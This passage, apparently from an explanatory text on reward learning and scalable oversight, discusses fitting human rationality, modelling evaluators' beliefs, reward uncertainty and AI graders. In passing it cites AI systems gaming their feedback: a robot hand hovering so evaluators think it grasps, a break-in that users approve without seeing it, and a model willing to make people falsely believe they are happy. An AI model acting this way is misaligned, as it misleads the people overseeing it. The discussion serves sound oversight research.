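Designers often set the rationality parameter β to 1 for every kind of feedback, although steering a robot arm is much harder than choosing between two videos. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to stop the robot. They gave a person four known rewards to aim for, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable.

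For example, if people pick an option worth 1 point more only 60% of the time, β is about 0.4. Suppose a robot knows that either A or B is better by 1 point, and sees a person choose between them once. With β = 0.4, it becomes 60% sure that the chosen option is better. If it assumes β = 5, it becomes 99% sure, but it will still be wrong 40% of the time.

Underestimating β does less harm than overestimating it. If the person is very reliable but the robot assumes β = 0.4, the robot still reaches 98% confidence after the person chooses the same option ten times. Ghosal and colleagues also found this asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, and they recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. When simulated people made many mistakes, fitting β gave much better results than assuming β = 1, and about the same results as using the true value.

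They also report that fitting β helps when people have systematic biases, both in simulation and in a study with real people. Chan and colleagues found that assuming Boltzmann-rationality was disastrous when people were biased, but they fixed β at 10. That probably explains the difference, because a fitted β falls when a bias leads to poor choices, so the robot learns little from those choices instead of learning the wrong thing. The robot therefore also misses the information that a correct model of the bias would extract.

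β also affects which type of feedback a robot should ask for. Designers often begin with demonstrations and then refine the reward with comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative when β is high and comparisons when it is low, even if people are equally reliable at both. A robot that overestimates people's skill will therefore keep asking for demonstrations when comparisons would teach it more.

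Fitting β cannot make misleading feedback useful. If raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a plain correct one 65% of the time, the best β for those pairs is zero, so the designers learn nothing from them. Calibration also requires cases where the designers already know the right answer, and people may judge more carefully when they know they are being tested.

### Modelling what the evaluator believed

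The evaluators who rewarded a robot hand for hovering in front of an object believed it was grasping the object. If the designers had known this, they could have counted the approval as evidence that grasping is good. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They represent each behaviour by the features it really has and the features the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator's score is the sum of the values of the believed features.

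In one example, an evaluator scores two programs with the same kind of security flaw but notices the flaw in only one. Suppose a working program earns 2 points and a security flaw subtracts 5. The evaluator gives 2 points to the program whose flaw it missed, because that program seems to work, and 2 − 5 = −3 to the other.

Ordinary fitting treats the two programs as equivalent, since both work and both have the flaw. It averages their scores to −0.5, which gives an inferred penalty of only 2.5 points for the flaw. If the evaluator missed nine flaws out of ten, the average would be 1.5 and the inferred penalty only 0.5. If the designers had a correct record of what the evaluator noticed, they would estimate the penalty from the second program alone. They would get 5 points, and could then correct the first program's score to −3.

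This works only if the evaluator notices a flaw at least once. Otherwise, the scores contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a reward that favours flaws fits the scores equally well. In general, Lang and Forré show that the scores determine the reward if the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believed they saw. Evaluators can therefore make many mistakes, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind of problem.

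Designers will never know exactly what an evaluator believed. Lang and Forré prove that an imprecise belief model is enough under two conditions:

- For every reward that the evaluator might have, the designers' model can reproduce both the true values of all behaviours and the scores the evaluator would give.
- Within the designers' model, the evaluator's actual scores are compatible with only one set of values for the behaviours.

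A more flexible model is more likely to satisfy the first condition but less likely to satisfy the second, because more rewards fit the scores. In another example, a hand must press a button on a two-by-two grid that the evaluator sees only from below. The scores determine the reward if the designers assume that mirror-image scenes are equally good, but not if they allow those scenes to have different values, because mirror images look identical from below.

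For language models, Lang and Forré propose using a capable model's internal activations as the features. A second set of activations would represent the evaluator's beliefs. These might come from the same model, prompted to think like a typical evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version. Designers would fit the reward to the second set and then apply it to the first.

If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, a simpler version of the proposal is to train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw and then have it score the full record. In the restaurant example, it would learn from the confirmation screen and then score a log that includes the break-in. It would penalise the break-in only if it had learned from other cases that people object to such things. Full logs would also be unlike anything in its training data. Lang and Forré call these ideas preliminary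 and did not test them.

### Keeping several possible rewards

Most reward models give each answer a single score, even when many different rewards fit the data. Dragan argues that designers should keep a probability distribution over rewards instead. For example, if people liked a few emojis, the system should remain unsure whether they would like many. She says this handles spurious correlations, but that a system trained on systematically biased feedback will still infer "very bad, wrong things".

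The theory supports the second half of this claim. In the example with options A, B and C, the robot kept a distribution over hypotheses but became almost certain of one from choices that contained no evidence for it. Bobu and colleagues similarly point out that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct but never test whether any of them is.

A distribution over possible rewards helps only if the policy also avoids answers to which those rewards give conflicting scores. Suppose one possible reward gives half a point for every emoji, while another gives half a point for each of the first two and subtracts half a point for each one after that. Both give 1 point for two emojis, but for forty the first gives 20 points and the second gives −18. If the first has a probability of 60%, forty emojis score 4.8 points on average, and a policy that maximises the average will still produce them.

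A distribution over the weights also doesn't help when a confounder gains weight because quality is hard to measure. In the length example, the distribution would narrow around the same weight of 0.59 on length as the data grew, unless the designers also modelled the noise in the quality measurements.

A distribution over rewards can help with misread feedback if it also covers models of the human. The robot that was unsure whether C had been available avoided the false conclusion, but its designers had to think of that possibility beforehand.

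### Asking a language model what people want

Designers may no longer need to infer what people want from crude feedback, because large language models can already describe it. Dragan once worried that a cleaning robot would not recognise that people care about a house of cards. By 2024, Google's Gemini could correctly answer whether they do. If a model can predict that people would object to a break-in, developers could ask it what people want instead of collecting thumbs-up ratings.

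Dragan called this promising but said nobody had a good way to turn such knowledge into a training target. In her example, truly improving people's lives would be very costly, and a model had to decide whether to make them falsely believe they were happy. The model answered no when the prompt asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when it asked for only a yes or no. A policy trained on these answers would learn different things depending on how the developers worded the question.

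This was a single example from a 2024 model. Developers were already using AI feedback in training, and Lang and Forré mention two approaches. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model compared answers using written principles, and its choices trained a reward model for harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2025) trained models to reason about the text of OpenAI's safety rules, and a language model that could read those rules graded the answers.

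More recent work tries to teach the reasons behind the principles. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

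Written principles do avoid some misread feedback. If the principles forbid break-ins, nobody has to infer from a hurried thumbs up whether users approve of them. An AI grader can also read whole logs that no user would open, so it could catch the break-in if it was logged.

Other errors move to the people who write the principles and to the models that apply them. A principle is also feedback, and someone has to decide what its writers meant. The robot ordered to stay out of the water, for example, could obey by standing still. A grader that treats a user's instructions as the best sign of what the user wants relies on a human model, which will be wrong for users who ask for something they would later regret.

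AI graders have their own faults. A grader built from a language model may inherit that model's values, as Christian and colleagues found reward models do. If its training included human ratings, it may also have learned to favour agreement or confidence. It also can't check claims against data it doesn't have, so a false claim about a television's resolution would mislead a grader without the product data, just as it misled the shoppers.
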